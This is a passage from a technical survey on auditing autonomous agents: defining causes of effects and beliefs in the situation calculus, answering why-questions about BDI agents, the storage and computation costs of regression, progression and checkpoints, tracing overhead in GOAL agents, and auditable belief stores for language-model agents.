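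For the bolted door, their cause is the first four actions: sensing, picking up the parcel, locking and bolting. The cause is always an initial part of the history, so it includes the sensing and the parcel only because they came earlier. Batusov and Soutchanski's definition is more useful to an auditor who wants to know who secured the door. But it does not show that the bolt would have secured the door even if no one had locked it, which someone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know.

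Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's influential account of causation, which uses equations between variables instead of a sequence of actions, also treats two events that were each sufficient as a joint cause. Batusov and Soutchanski prove that if one of Halpern and Pearl's models is translated into the situation calculus, an event is a cause by itself in the model exactly when it appears in the causal chain for every order in which the events could have occurred. For the lock and the bolt, the order decides which of them is in the chain, and an auditor with a dated log has no reason to ignore that order.

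Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, study quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature. They keep a single primary cause and change the test instead. Their test replaces the cause, and every action whose effect it pre-empted, with actions that do nothing. They prove that the effect then disappears, provided that none of the conditions that drive the quantity held at the start and that the altered history is still possible. Applied to the door, the same idea would neutralise both the lock and the bolt, and the auditor could then see which one was the cause and which was pre-empted.

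### What caused the robot to know

The effect an auditor wants to explain can be a state of knowledge. *Knowing Why* (Khan and Lespérance, 2021) extends Batusov and Soutchanski's definition to such effects and lets sensing actions be causes. In one of its examples, a thief goes to a bank, waits in the queue, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals the card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. Going to the bank and peeking cause the thief to know the PIN. Those two actions, together with stealing the card and withdrawing the money, cause the thief to have $500. Peeking changes only what the thief knows, but it helps cause a physical effect because nobody can withdraw money without knowing the PIN.

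The same approach can include the sensing at step 1 in the explanation of the failed trip. Suppose the engineer adds a precondition that the robot sets out only if it believes the door is unlocked. The search still finds the attempt and the locking, but now also has to find what made the robot believe the door was unlocked. The robot formed that belief by sensing at step 1, so the chain is now sensing, locking and setting out.

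Khan and Lespérance's theory does not quite allow this, because it uses knowledge instead of belief and assumes that agents observe every action. The robot would know about the locking and could not set out. In *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, Khan and Soutchanski (2019) suggest removing this assumption by replacing knowledge with belief and belief revision, but they leave the work for later. An engineer would have to combine the definition of cause with a theory of hidden actions such as Fang and Liu's.

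An agent may also know every action that was taken and still not know what caused an effect. In another of Khan and Lespérance's examples, an agent holding a block drops it, quenches it, quenches a second block, picks up the first block and drops it again. The first block ends up broken. If it was fragile from the start, the first drop broke it and is the only cause. If it wasn't, the second drop broke it, and the causes also include quenching the block, which made it fragile, picking it up, and the first drop, which left the gripper free to pick it up. An agent that doesn't know whether the block was fragile at the start knows only that the first drop was a cause and that quenching the other block was not. If it knows that only glass blocks were fragile at the start, it can find out the rest by checking whether the block is glass. An auditor who has a complete log but doesn't know the initial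 state has the same problem, and may be able to solve it with a similar test.

Khan and Soutchanski report a proof that the causes in a chain are sufficient for the effect, but that the effect may still occur without some of them. In the block example, if the block was not fragile at the start and the agent had skipped both the first drop and the pick-up, the agent would still have been holding the block after quenching it, and the last drop would still have broken it.

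*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) adds goals and intentions. In this theory, one agent can ask another to adopt a goal, so a request can cause an intention. Khan's example involves a rescue drone, which may fly to a place only if it does not know of a thunderstorm there, and a controller that knows about a storm. If a dispatcher had asked the parcel robot to make its delivery, an auditor could use the same approach to trace the robot's intention back to that request.

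### The reasons a program acted on

An event can contribute to an action without being anything the program considered. To find the program's reasons, an auditor needs a record of how it made the choice. This is easiest for BDI agents, which engineers program in terms of beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions. Such an agent has a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a guard that must follow from its beliefs and goals, and a list of things to do. The parcel robot might have this plan:

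deliver(parcel, room 2) : {holding the parcel, door unlocked} ← go(2)

When the robot gets the goal of delivering the parcel to room 2, it may use the plan if it believes that it is holding the parcel and that the door is unlocked.

Koen Hindriks in 2012 and Michael Winikoff in 2017 designed ways to answer a programmer's why-questions from a stored trace of such an agent's run. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, adapted the idea for people who use robots but don't program them. Their system works with an agent language called Gwendolen and has a rule for each kind of question. Each rule finds the most recent earlier event in the trace that answers the question, and the user can then ask about that event in turn. For the parcel robot, the answers would be:

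| Question | Answer | Event in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the robot set out for room 2? | It had selected a plan that included the trip | Plan selected at step 4 |
| Why did it select that plan? | It had the goal of delivering the parcel, and it believed that it was holding the parcel and that the door was unlocked | Goal added, and guard found true at step 4 |
| Why did it believe that the door was unlocked? | It had perceived this | Perception at step 1 |
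| Why did it have the goal? | The programmer had supplied it | Start of the run |

The search for the belief's source runs backwards from step 4, so it finds the reading at step 1 even if the auditor asks after step 6.

Winikoff's system assumed that an agent finishes one plan before starting anything else. Koeman and colleagues gave each intention an identification number, so the rules can follow one intention while the agent works on several. If the robot had also been looking for a charging point in room 2, a user could tell from the numbers whether it set out to deliver the parcel or to charge its battery. Their system also translates logical terms into ordinary phrases. By default, it stops once it has explained why the agent selected a plan or formed an intention, but the user can click for more.

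These explanations can leave out why the agent chose one plan over another. By default, Gwendolen uses the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. Suppose the robot also had a plan to check the door again before leaving, and that plan's guard was also true. The robot would have skipped this plan only because it came later in the program, but the explanation would include only the goal and beliefs behind the plan it used. The trace records which plans were applicable, so an auditor can find the alternative there. Winikoff's system also answers "why not?" questions, which Koeman and colleagues left for future work.

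There is little evidence so far that these explanations help users. Koeman and colleagues tried their prototype on tutorial programs and on an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. They showed sample explanations to the aircraft program's developers, who said these would be useful to the expert operators. The operators did not take part, and Koeman and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor any measure of understanding. They also mention two related evaluations, without giving figures. A tool for answering why-questions about Java programs helped developers fix failures substantially faster, but those programs were not BDI agents. Winikoff and others tested explanations of agents' plans, but the researchers had written the explanations by hand.

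### Where the answers disagree

Suppose the sensor shows an unlocked door at step 1, the lock sends a message at step 2 that the door is unlocked, and the robot stops relying on a sensor reading after two steps. By step 4, the stored justification for "the door is unlocked" rests on the message alone. But the robot acquired the belief at step 1 and never lost it, so under Batusov and Soutchanski's definition the cause is still the sensing. They classify actions that protect an effect already achieved as maintenance causes, and the message seems to be one. An auditor should therefore examine the message to judge whether the belief was well supported at step 4, and the sensor to find out how the robot came to have it.

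The cause of a failure can also be something the robot had no reason to consider. The turning of the key is in the causal chain for the failed trip, but it was not among the robot's reasons for going, because the robot did not know about it.

The hardest mismatch to notice is when an agent's belief is justified but did not cause its action. Suppose the engineer forgot to include the door in the plan's guard, so the robot sets out whenever it is holding the parcel. At step 4, the robot still believes that the door is unlocked, and its stored justification for this belief is sound. The trace shows that the guard tested only for the parcel, so the robot would have left even if it had believed the door was locked. It would therefore be wrong, though an easy mistake, to report that the robot left because it believed the door was unlocked. The engineer needs to repair the plan.

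## What long histories cost

The robot's story has six steps, so an auditor can replay it by hand. A robot that delivers parcels for several years may perform a million actions. With a history that long, the way the robot represents change determines how much it has to store and how long it takes to answer each question.

### Four separate costs

A long history can take a lot of space to store and a lot of computation to update after each action or to answer questions about the present or the past. These demands vary independently. Regression makes updates fast but questions about the present slow to answer, while progression reverses this and keeps no record of the past.

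The table compares five designs. *T* is the number of actions so far, and *F* is the number of ground fluents, meaning fluents applied to named objects, such as "door 7 is locked". Each action changes *r* ground fluents on average, and *k* is the number of actions between checkpoints.

| Design | Storage | Updating after an action | Question about now | Question about the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
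| Initial description and action log, with regression | The description and *T* actions | Add one action | Regress through *T* actions, then reason from the description | Regress through the actions before that time, then reason from the description |
| Latest knowledge base only, with progression | One knowledge base, which may grow | Progress the knowledge base | Reason from the knowledge base | No answer |
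| Dated changes, in a separate list for each fluent | *rT* entries | Add *r* entries | Read the end of one list | Search one list |
| A full copy after every action | *FT* entries | Write *F* entries | Read one entry | Read one entry |
| Checkpoints and change records | *rT* + *FT*/*k* entries | Write *r* entries, and *F* more every *k* actions | Read one entry of the current state | Load a checkpoint and replay fewer than *k* actions |

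The last three rows apply to an agent that, for each ground fluent, either knows its value or knows nothing about it. A belief such as "the door is locked or jammed" cannot be stored as a list of separate values, and an agent that holds such beliefs must also spend computation on reasoning.

Regression takes the least computation for questions about the earliest steps. To find out whether the door was locked when the robot set out at step 4, an auditor regresses through only the three actions before it, even if the robot has performed a million since.

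### Questions that double in length

Regression replaces a fluent with the right side of its successor state axiom, so the question grows whenever that side mentions more than one fluent. Suppose the rooms of a building lie in a row, and running a fan draws smoke from each room into the one before it:

Smoke(*i*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ (*a* = fan ∧ Smoke(*i* + 1, *s*)) ∨ Smoke(*i*, *s*)

Room *i* is smoky after the fan runs if either it or the next room was smoky before. The question "Is room 1 smoky?" then regresses as follows:

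1. Removing the last run of the fan gives Smoke(1) ∨ Smoke(2), which mentions two facts.
2. Removing the run before that replaces each of these with two more, giving Smoke(1) ∨ Smoke(2) ∨ Smoke(2) ∨ Smoke(3).
3. Removing a third run gives eight.

After 20 runs, the formula contains 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 facts about smoke, but they concern only 21 rooms, so nearly all are repeats. A program can delete the repeats here because "*p* or *p*" means the same as *p*, but axioms that mix "and", "or" and "not" may be harder to simplify.

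An axiom can mention a second fluent without causing doubling. The robot's axiom for At also mentions Locked, but the axiom for Locked mentions no other fluent. If the robot tries to enter room 2 twenty times, regression turns At(2) into at most 20 copies of ¬Locked and one copy of At(2). The smoke formula doubles because each new fact splits in two again at the next step.

Growth is easiest to control when an action's effects don't depend on any fluents. Ewin, Pearce and Vassos (2014), in *Transforming Situation Calculus Action Theories for Optimised Reasoning*, describe such successor state axioms as context-free:

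*F*(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*x*, *a*) ∨ (*F*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*x*, *a*))

The conditions γ⁺ and γ⁻ no longer contain *s*. For a particular action and a named object, a program can work out both conditions from the names alone. The right side then becomes "true", "false" or *F*(*x*, *s*), so a question about one door never gets longer. A question about all doors grows by at most one exception per locking. For example, "Is every door locked?", regressed through the locking of door 7, becomes "Was every door other than door 7 locked?"

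Even when every fluent is context-free, a question about knowledge can double in length each time a program applies the rule for regressing knowledge, as van Ditmarsch, Herzig and de Lima (2008) point out in *An Optimal Method for Reasoning about Actions*. The rule has one half for each possible sensor reading, and the original question appears in both halves. An agent planning 20 sensing actions could therefore end up with 2²⁰ copies of the question. An auditor whose log contains the readings avoids this doubling, because each reading makes one half of the rule false. This leaves a single copy of the question, with one extra condition for each reading.

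### What sharing saves

A program can avoid the repetition by storing each distinct subformula once and referring to it by name. In the smoke example, it would define "room 1 is smoky after run 20" in terms of rooms 1 and 2 after run 19, and so on back to the start. The question then involves one fact after run 20, two after run 19 and eventually 21 at the start, which makes 231 facts instead of more than a million copies. In general, the program needs at most one definition per ground fluent per step. An agent gets the same reduction by numbering its steps.

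If the agent knows which rooms were smoky at the start, the program can fill in all 231 values in a single pass. If the agent knows nothing about the 21 rooms, the building could have started in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways, and the program has to establish whether the answer is the same in all of them. Sharing shortens the question but doesn't rule out any of these starting states. The program doesn't have to check them one at a time, and for the smoke it can immediately determine that the answer depends on whether any room was smoky. But for arbitrary axioms about yes-or-no facts, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

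Van Ditmarsch, Herzig and de Lima avoid regression altogether. They translate the theory into a logic that treats physical actions as assignments of new values to fluents and observations as public announcements, and the translation is at most polynomially longer than the original. The time or memory a program then needs to check whether a formula can be true depends on whose knowledge it concerns:

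- For one agent, the problem is in nondeterministic polynomial time. A program can quickly check a proposed solution, but finding one may take exponential time.
- For several agents, a program needs at most polynomial memory.
- With common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on), it needs at most exponential time.

Reasoning about knowledge has the same complexity when nothing changes, so in this setting actions add no new level of difficulty. The result covers only yes-or-no fluents and observations in which all agents learn *that* something is true, as opposed to sensing *whether* it is. If the log includes the readings, an auditor can work within this restriction by entering each one as an observation that the door was locked or an observation that it was unlocked. However, the result does not cover the person turning the key, because van Ditmarsch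 and colleagues assume that agents learn about every action.

No program can decide every question in full first-order logic, but Belle describes several restrictions that help. Engineers can limit the description of the initial situation to an ordinary database, but the agent must then treat every fact missing from it as false, which is a poor assumption for a robot. They can instead require the agent to have complete knowledge of whatever a question mentions by the time it asks the question, so the robot would sense the door before reasoning about it. They can also limit the reasoner's power and accept that it will miss some conclusions.

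### How much one update can add

An agent that progresses its knowledge base moves the work from the question to the update. The updated knowledge base may be larger than the old one, and its size affects the cost of every later question. In *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, Jens Claßen and Daxin Liu prove upper bounds on this growth for the three classes of theory that allow first-order progression. They measure size by counting atomic formulas, connectives and quantifiers. The bounds use four quantities:

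- *n* is the size of the knowledge base before the action.
- *m* is the size of the successor state axioms.
- *c* is the number of individual facts that the action may change, counting only fluents on which its effects are local.
- *d* is the depth of the dependency graph, meaning the longest chain in which the action's effect on one widely changed fluent depends on another fluent, whose change depends on a third, and so on.

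| Class of theory | Size after one action |
|---|---|
| Local-effect | O(2^*c* (*n* + *m*)) |
| Normal | O(2^*c* (*n* + *m*)²) |
| Acyclic | O(2^(*c*+*d*) (*n* + *m*)) |

O means the bound holds up to a constant factor. The factor 2^*c* comes from forgetting. Moving a parcel from room 1 to room 2 may change two facts, "the parcel is in room 1" and "the parcel is in room 2". Their old values have four possible combinations, so the program makes four copies of the knowledge base, fills in a different combination in each, and joins the copies with "or".

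The bound for normal theories contains a square because each sentence that implies a widely changed fluent can be paired with each sentence the fluent implies, so ten of each can produce 100 new sentences. In an acyclic theory, forgetting one fluent can pass its conditions on to two others. The number of copies can therefore double at each level of the graph, which gives the factor 2^*d*.

For a fixed vocabulary, *c* cannot exceed a constant, so Claßen and Liu describe growth in local-effect theories as linear in the size of the theory. But the constant can be enormous. Their general limit on *c* is the number of local-effect fluents times *b*^*a*, where *b* is the number of objects the action names and *a* is the largest number of arguments any predicate takes. Ten fluents with two arguments each and an action that names three objects give 10 × 3² = 90, and 2⁹⁰ is about 10²⁷. Most actions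 change far fewer facts, so an engineer should calculate *c* for each action instead of using the general limit.

### What happens after many updates

All three bounds concern a single action. To see what they permit over a sequence, let *A* be the factor by which one action can enlarge a local-effect theory, including the constant hidden by the O. If *N* is the present size, the next size is at most *A*(*N* + *m*). Applying this *t* times, with *A* at least 2, gives a size of at most:

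*A*^*t* (*n* + 2*m*)

This bound is polynomial in the size of the theory but exponential in the number of actions. Even with a factor of 2, the bound allows the knowledge base to become more than a million times larger after 20 actions. Acyclic theories have the same kind of bound with a larger factor. For normal theories, each action can square the size. If we ignore the constant factors and *m*, a knowledge base of size 100 could grow to 100² after one action, 100⁴ after two and 100³² = 10⁶⁴ after five.

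These calculations give upper bounds, and many agents stay far below them. If the robot knows that a door is unlocked and sees someone lock it, the copy of the knowledge base in which the door was previously locked is contradictory, so the program can delete it and the knowledge base stays the same size. However, Ewin and colleagues state that incomplete or disjunctive information would normally make the progressed theory grow exponentially with the number of actions. With a finite number of yes-or-no facts, this growth must eventually stop, because the agent can instead use a list of the states it considers possible. But 10,000 facts allow 2^10,000 states, so this limit doesn't help in practice.

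Dividing the knowledge base into parts can also help, because when an action affects only one part, the program has to copy and update only that part. Ponomaryov and Soutchanski found cases where a division survives repeated updates, but concluded that there is little hope of keeping the parts properly separate if they share a fluent.

Repeating the bounds also assumes that the theory still belongs to its class when the next action happens, which is not guaranteed for normal theories. Suppose the robot knows that if the guard is on duty, everything in room 1 is insured, and that if he is off duty, everything in room 1 is labelled. The guard then goes off duty. The robot has to forget whether he was on duty before, and it is left with this sentence:

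Either everything in room 1 is insured, or everything in room 1 is labelled.

A porter now empties room 1, which changes the location of everything in it. The program can use the method for normal theories to forget the old locations only if it has separate sentences of the form "if something is in room 1, then …" or "if …, then it is in room 1". The robot's original sentences could be written this way, but the new one can't, so the bound for normal theories does not apply to the porter's action. An engineer therefore has to check the form of the knowledge base again before each such update.

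### Answering questions after an update

For all three classes, Claßen and Liu show that a program can still decide what follows after an update if the knowledge base starts in one of two fragments of first-order logic. One is the two-variable fragment, whose sentences use at most two variables. It can express "every room with an alarm is joined to a room with a lamp", but the natural way of writing "if *x* leads to *y* and *y* leads to *z*, then *x* leads to *z*" needs three. The other consists of universal theories with constants, in which every sentence states that something holds for all objects and the only function symbols are names. It includes "every parcel in room 1 is insured" but not "some parcel is in room 1".

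A knowledge base may not stay in the two-variable fragment after an update, because forgetting a predicate can produce a theory that two variables cannot express. Earlier work showed that universal theories with constants always have an updated theory in the same fragment, but that it may be infinite, and no program can always tell whether a finite one exists. In the three classes, a finite one always exists.

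Deciding what follows from the knowledge base can still take a lot of computation. In both fragments the problem is coNEXPTIME-complete, which implies that no program can solve every case in polynomial time. In the two-variable fragment, if a conclusion does not follow, some counterexample has a number of objects at most exponential in the size of the sentences. If the knowledge base has grown exponentially with the number of actions, this limit becomes doubly exponential in the number of actions. Claßen and Liu note a lack of implementations and benchmarks for theories this expressive, so it is unclear how close a working agent would come to these worst cases.

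Researchers have also found special cases that need less computation. In one, the knowledge base is proper⁺, meaning it amounts to a possibly infinite set of disjunctions about named objects. If the axioms are also restricted, a program can update such a knowledge base efficiently and answer certain queries in polynomial time.

### Limiting what the agent knows at any one time

*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) limits the number of things that are true at once. A theory is bounded by *b* if, in every executable situation, each fluent is true of fewer than *b* objects or combinations of objects. The main example is a warehouse with *k* storage locations and a shipping dock, each of which holds at most one item. Any number of different items may pass through over time, but the warehouse never holds more than *k* + 1 at once.

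The warehouse is bounded because of its physical layout. De Giacomo and colleagues also describe three other ways to obtain a bounded theory:

- The engineer can block any action that would exceed the limit. A phone with a full memory, for example, cannot take another photo until its owner deletes one.
- The engineer can write the axioms so that every action removes at least as many facts from each fluent as it adds.
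- The engineer can let facts persist for only a limited number of steps unless something renews them.

For bounded theories, a program can decide whether a wide range of properties hold over all possible runs, even though there are infinitely many objects and situations. It treats two situations as the same state if they differ only in which objects are involved. For example, a warehouse with one red parcel on the dock is equivalent to one with a blue parcel there if no fluent distinguishes the two parcels. This leaves finitely many states, which the program can search. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. The method also works when the agent's initial information is incomplete, and it can test whether a theory whose initial situation is bounded stays bounded.

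The history can keep growing even when the size of the present state is bounded. A warehouse with ten locations that has handled a million parcels may need only ten entries to describe its contents today, but an auditor who asks about last year's parcels needs the log. Letting facts expire also creates a problem, because the agent can lose a belief without any event that contradicts it, and an auditor who doesn't know the expiry rule can't explain the loss.

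### A calculation with checkpoints

If an agent's knowledge consists of separate facts, the resources it needs to keep its history are easy to calculate. Suppose the agent has 10,000 ground fluents and performs 1,000,000 actions, each of which changes three fluents. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

Saving a full copy of the agent's state after each of 1,000,000 actions, at 10,000 entries per copy, takes 10¹⁰ entries. Recording only the changes takes 3 × 10⁶ entries, about 1/3,333 as many, but an auditor would then have to replay all 1,000,000 actions to rebuild the final state. If the agent also saves a full copy every 1,000 actions, these 1,000 checkpoints add 10⁷ entries, and the auditor has to replay at most 999 actions to rebuild any state.

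| Actions between checkpoints | Entries in checkpoints | Entries in change records | Most changes to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 297 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,997 |
| 3,333 | About 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 9,996 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 29,997 |

In general, the agent stores *rT* + *FT*/*k* entries, and the auditor reads a checkpoint of *F* entries and replays at most *r*(*k* − 1) changes. Doubling the interval halves the storage for checkpoints and roughly doubles the longest replay. A reasonable starting point is *k* = *F*/*r*, which is about 3,333 here. At that interval, the checkpoints take as much space as the change records, and the longest replay takes about as many steps as loading a checkpoint. Lengthening the interval from there can save at most half of the total storage, and shortening it can save at most half of the auditor's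 work.

An auditor with a question about a single fact may not need checkpoints. Kowalski's design keeps a separate list of changes for each fluent. The 3,000,000 changes would then average 300 per list, and a program can search a list of that length in about nine comparisons. Checkpoints are more useful when the auditor needs the whole state, for instance to find out what else the agent could have concluded when it made a decision.

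Whether full copies are practical depends on what each entry contains. Two bits are enough to record "true", "false" or "unknown", so 10¹⁰ such entries take 2.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If each entry also has a time, a source and a justification, it might take 100 bytes. Full copies would then need a terabyte, while checkpoints every 1,000 actions with change records would need 1.3 gigabytes. With full copies, the agent would also have to write 10,000 entries after each action instead of three.

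The agent could log its actions instead of the changes they caused, which would take 1,000,000 entries instead of 3,000,000. Replaying actions is more work, because the auditor has to apply the axioms that were in force at the time, but it also provides a test. If replaying the logged actions and observations from one checkpoint does not produce the next checkpoint, then the log is missing something that changed the agent's knowledge base, or the auditor is using the wrong axioms or update procedure. The test would not reveal that a person had locked the door unseen, because neither the log nor the checkpoints record the locking.

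This calculation does not hold for an agent with disjunctive beliefs. Its checkpoints have no fixed size, and forgetting one fact can change many sentences, so a single action may cause far more than three changes. Saving the rewritten sentences takes more space, but the auditor then does not have to repeat the progression.

### Combining regression with progression

An agent can also use checkpoints for its own reasoning. *ALPprolog (2011)*, which presents a language for programming agents, mentions a version of GOLOG by Sardina and Vassos that periodically updates its description of the initial situation. Standard GOLOG never does this. An agent that updated every 1,000 actions would never have to regress a question about the present through more than 1,000 actions. If an engineer archived each updated description, an auditor could use the archive as a set of checkpoints that took no extra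 reasoning to produce.

Ewin and colleagues go further by shortening the list of recent actions before the agent updates its knowledge base. The agent can swap neighbouring actions if their order makes no difference to any fluent. It can also drop an action that the next one dominates, meaning that every fluent ends up with the same value whether or not the earlier action took place. In one of their examples, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, a player moves to one position and then pushes a block from another. The push determines where the player ends up, so the agent can drop the move.

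This can remove actions that would be difficult or impossible to progress in first-order logic. Delaying progression can also help even when every action allows it. Suppose the robot believes that the storeroom door is locked or jammed, and further actions would spread this uncertainty to other facts. If the robot keeps those actions in its list and later senses the door, the reading may show which is true before the uncertainty enlarges the knowledge base. Until then, the robot has to regress its questions through a longer list.

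Ewin and colleagues study actions that set fluents, such as a player's position, to definite values. If the effects are unconditional, the tests for swapping and dropping actions each take time proportional to the number of effects. With conditional effects, the test for dropping an action can take time exponential in the size of the conditions and the number of values the action might give the same fluent. Ewin and colleagues expect this test to be feasible in practice because both are usually small.

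However, the shortened list is no longer a record of what happened. Suppose a person locks a door, the robot picks up a parcel, and the person unlocks the door again. Locking the door and picking up the parcel don't affect each other, so the agent can swap them, which puts the locking just before the unlocking. The unlocking dominates the locking, so the agent can drop the earlier action. With only the pickup and the unlocking left in the list, the agent can still correctly answer every question about the present and the future. But if an auditor asks whether the door was locked when the robot picked up the parcel, regression over the shortened list gives the wrong answer. Ewin and colleagues state that an agent that also has to reason about the past needs a separate mechanism to keep the true history and the original theory. An engineer should therefore shorten only a working copy of the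 history and archive the original.

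## Recording beliefs in running agents

An agent can archive its history only if its program records that history while the agent runs, which takes time from the agent's task. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017) measured how much time this recording takes in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*. Omniscient debugging records a run so completely that a programmer can return to any earlier moment in it. Agent programmers need this because their programs most often fail by selecting the wrong action, and the fault behind that choice often lies in a much earlier state.

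For languages such as Java, tracing takes a lot of time and storage. Koeman and colleagues list earlier tools that slowed programs by a factor of 2 to 300, some of which wrote hundreds of megabytes per second. They expected agent programs to need far less of both, because a tracer could record events such as a new belief or a dropped goal instead of every change to every variable.

### Four ways to trace a run

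Koeman and colleagues used a test program written in GOAL, a language in which an agent chooses actions by querying its beliefs and goals. Four agents controlled characters in Unreal Tournament 3, a fast shooting game. The researchers ran the program for one minute at a time, ten times without a trace and ten times with each kind of trace, and counted decision cycles. In each cycle, an agent takes in what it perceives, updates its beliefs and selects an action.

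| What the trace contains | Storage per agent per minute | Cycles per minute, all four agents | Difference from no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | – | 3,256 | – |
| Incoming percepts and messages | 2 MB | 3,266 | None of significance |
| The same, with every change to beliefs and goals | 4 MB | 2,974 | −9% |
| The same, with locations in the source code | 5–6 MB | 2,937 | −10% |
| Full states | About 390 MB | 316 | −90% |

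The storage column understates how much storage full states need, because the agents that saved them completed only a tenth as many cycles. Full states took about 5 megabytes per cycle, while changes with source locations took about 7 kilobytes, a ratio of nearly 700.

The traces also differ in how quickly a programmer can rebuild a state. If the trace contains only incoming percepts and messages, the programmer has to restart the agent and feed them in again, which took about 2.5 seconds for the whole minute. Going back a single step from the end takes almost as long, because the agent must start from the beginning. When the trace recorded changes, the debugger could move through the whole run in either direction in about 0.5 seconds.

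Storage grew in proportion to running time, reaching roughly 50 megabytes per agent after ten minutes. At that rate, an agent would fill about 7 gigabytes in a day. If rebuilding time also grows in proportion, going back from the end of that day to its start would take 12 minutes, unless the program also saved checkpoints. A delivery robot would probably record much less, since the game produced about 100 events a second. These figures come from one program on one computer in 2017, so the proportions are a better guide than the absolute numbers.

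### Why inputs or actions alone are not enough

Recording only the inputs added no measurable overhead, and it would be enough for a deterministic agent, because the same inputs at the same moments would produce the same beliefs. But agents in a multi-agent system run in parallel, and the order of their steps varies from run to run. A program may also pick a random element from a list or try its rules in a random order. Some of these choices happen inside the logic system that holds the beliefs, where the agent language cannot record them.

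Suppose the parcel robot's program tries two rules in random order, one for going to room 2 and one for checking the door again. In the real run the robot set out for room 2, but in the replay it may check the door instead. The log has no sensor reading for that check because the real robot never made it, and from that point the replay no longer matches the real run.

A list of the agent's actions, like add and delete lists, does not reliably show what changed, because some actions change nothing, such as dropping a goal the agent does not have. Koeman and colleagues therefore store the actual changes each action made.

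Some changes do not come from any instruction in the program. When a GOAL agent achieves a goal, the interpreter (the software that runs the program) deletes the goal automatically. Logging commands added to the program's own code would not record this deletion, so the tracer has to be part of the interpreter.

Source locations are useful because many paths through a program can lead to the same state. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had the goal of holding a block and believed it was at the block, but never picked it up. The developer filtered the trace for the moments when the agent had both that goal and that belief, stepped through the code from there, and found some decision rules in the wrong order. The belief record alone would have shown that the agent chose its action badly despite having good information, but not which rules to repair.

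### Did tracing change what the agents did?

A 10 per cent slowdown from tracing could matter. If the person with the key comes past at a fixed time, a slightly slower robot may find the door locked when a faster one would have got through. The trace would then accurately record a failure that the tracing had helped to cause.

Koeman and colleagues checked for this with GOAL programs that pairs of first-year students had written to control robots in a simulated block-collecting task. They tested 84 single-agent systems and 42 three-agent systems. They first ran each system 100 times without tracing to find its failures, then counted how many further runs it took to see all those failures again, with and without tracing. The experiment took almost 23,000 runs and about 330 hours.

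The single-agent systems showed all their failures on every run, traced or not. The multi-agent systems needed 11 runs on average to show theirs, and a few needed up to 300. Every failure appeared again under tracing, and no new ones appeared. The number of runs needed did not differ significantly with and without tracing (*p* = 0.43). Koeman and colleagues left out failures caused by time-outs and a few extreme cases that needed more than 500 runs.

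This is good evidence that a programmer can leave the tracer on while looking for faults. It is weaker evidence for an auditor, who cares about one particular run. The experiment compared which failures a system can produce, so tracing could still have changed when or how often they happened. Student programs in a fairly static environment are also an easier test than a building full of people.

*Omniscient Debugging for GOAL Agents in Eclipse (Demonstration)* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) presents an implementation of the tracer in Eclipse, a widely used programming environment. The system that answers why-questions about Gwendolen agents also works from such a trace. According to *Designing a source-level debugger for cognitive agent programs* (2017), by the same researchers, the tools for the languages 2APL and Agent Factory already let a programmer inspect all of an agent's past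 states, but do not connect those states to the code being executed.

### Giving a language-model agent a belief store

A GOAL tracer can record beliefs because every GOAL agent has a belief base. An agent built on a large language model takes in and produces text, and its software need not contain a list of beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, object to a trend in which designers treat notions such as belief as unnecessary. They also point out that many language-model agents keep a text description of the world, which an engineer could map onto the belief base of a BDI agent.

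The simplest approach is to save what goes into and comes out of each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every call to an agent produce a record with the time, the agent's name, the call that triggered it, the tools it used, and its state before and after. A developer can then step through the stored states up to the point of failure. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) recommends saving a snapshot of the agent's beliefs before each decision, and borrows the term "beliefs" from BDI agents.

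Saving the whole input each time has the same drawback as saving GOAL's full states. Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to a conversation that the model reads in full each time. After 1,000 calls, the conversation is a million tokens long, but the saved inputs total about 500 million. Storing only the additions avoids this, as long as the software also records anything it cut or summarised before passing the text to the model.

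A saved conversation still does not list the agent's beliefs, so an auditor who wants to know what the agent believed about the door has to interpret the text. An explicit store of beliefs would spare the auditor that work. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for such stores, designed around the questions they should answer, such as when a belief arose, what justifies it, which process produced it, and which beliefs the agent held at a given time. The agent's software still has to supply the entries.

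### Proposing, checking and storing a belief

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, go further and put a check between the language model and the store. They use "belief" as an engineering term for a commitment that rests on evidence and guides later action, and make no claim that language models have beliefs as people do. Each belief in their store is a node in a graph, with five values:

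- its strength;
- the uncertainty about it;
- the evidence for it;
- the reliability of its source;
- a score for how open it is to manipulation.

An update goes through three stages. Suppose the parcel robot runs on a language model and receives a message that the door to room 2 is unlocked.

1. **Propose.** The model extracts the claim from the message, marks the words that support it, and suggests how far to raise the strength of "the door is unlocked". It also reports how confident it is that it has read the message correctly.
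2. **Verify.** The software checks who sent the message, when, and whether any signature is valid. It traces each source back to its origin, so three messages that all repeat one report from the lock count as a single piece of evidence. It also looks for signs of pressure, such as urgency or appeals to authority.
3. **Commit.** The software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it back until someone can verify it, or rejects it. It records the evidence, the checks and the decision.

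For a change in strength, the largest step that the software allows is:

*B* = η*Q*(1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)

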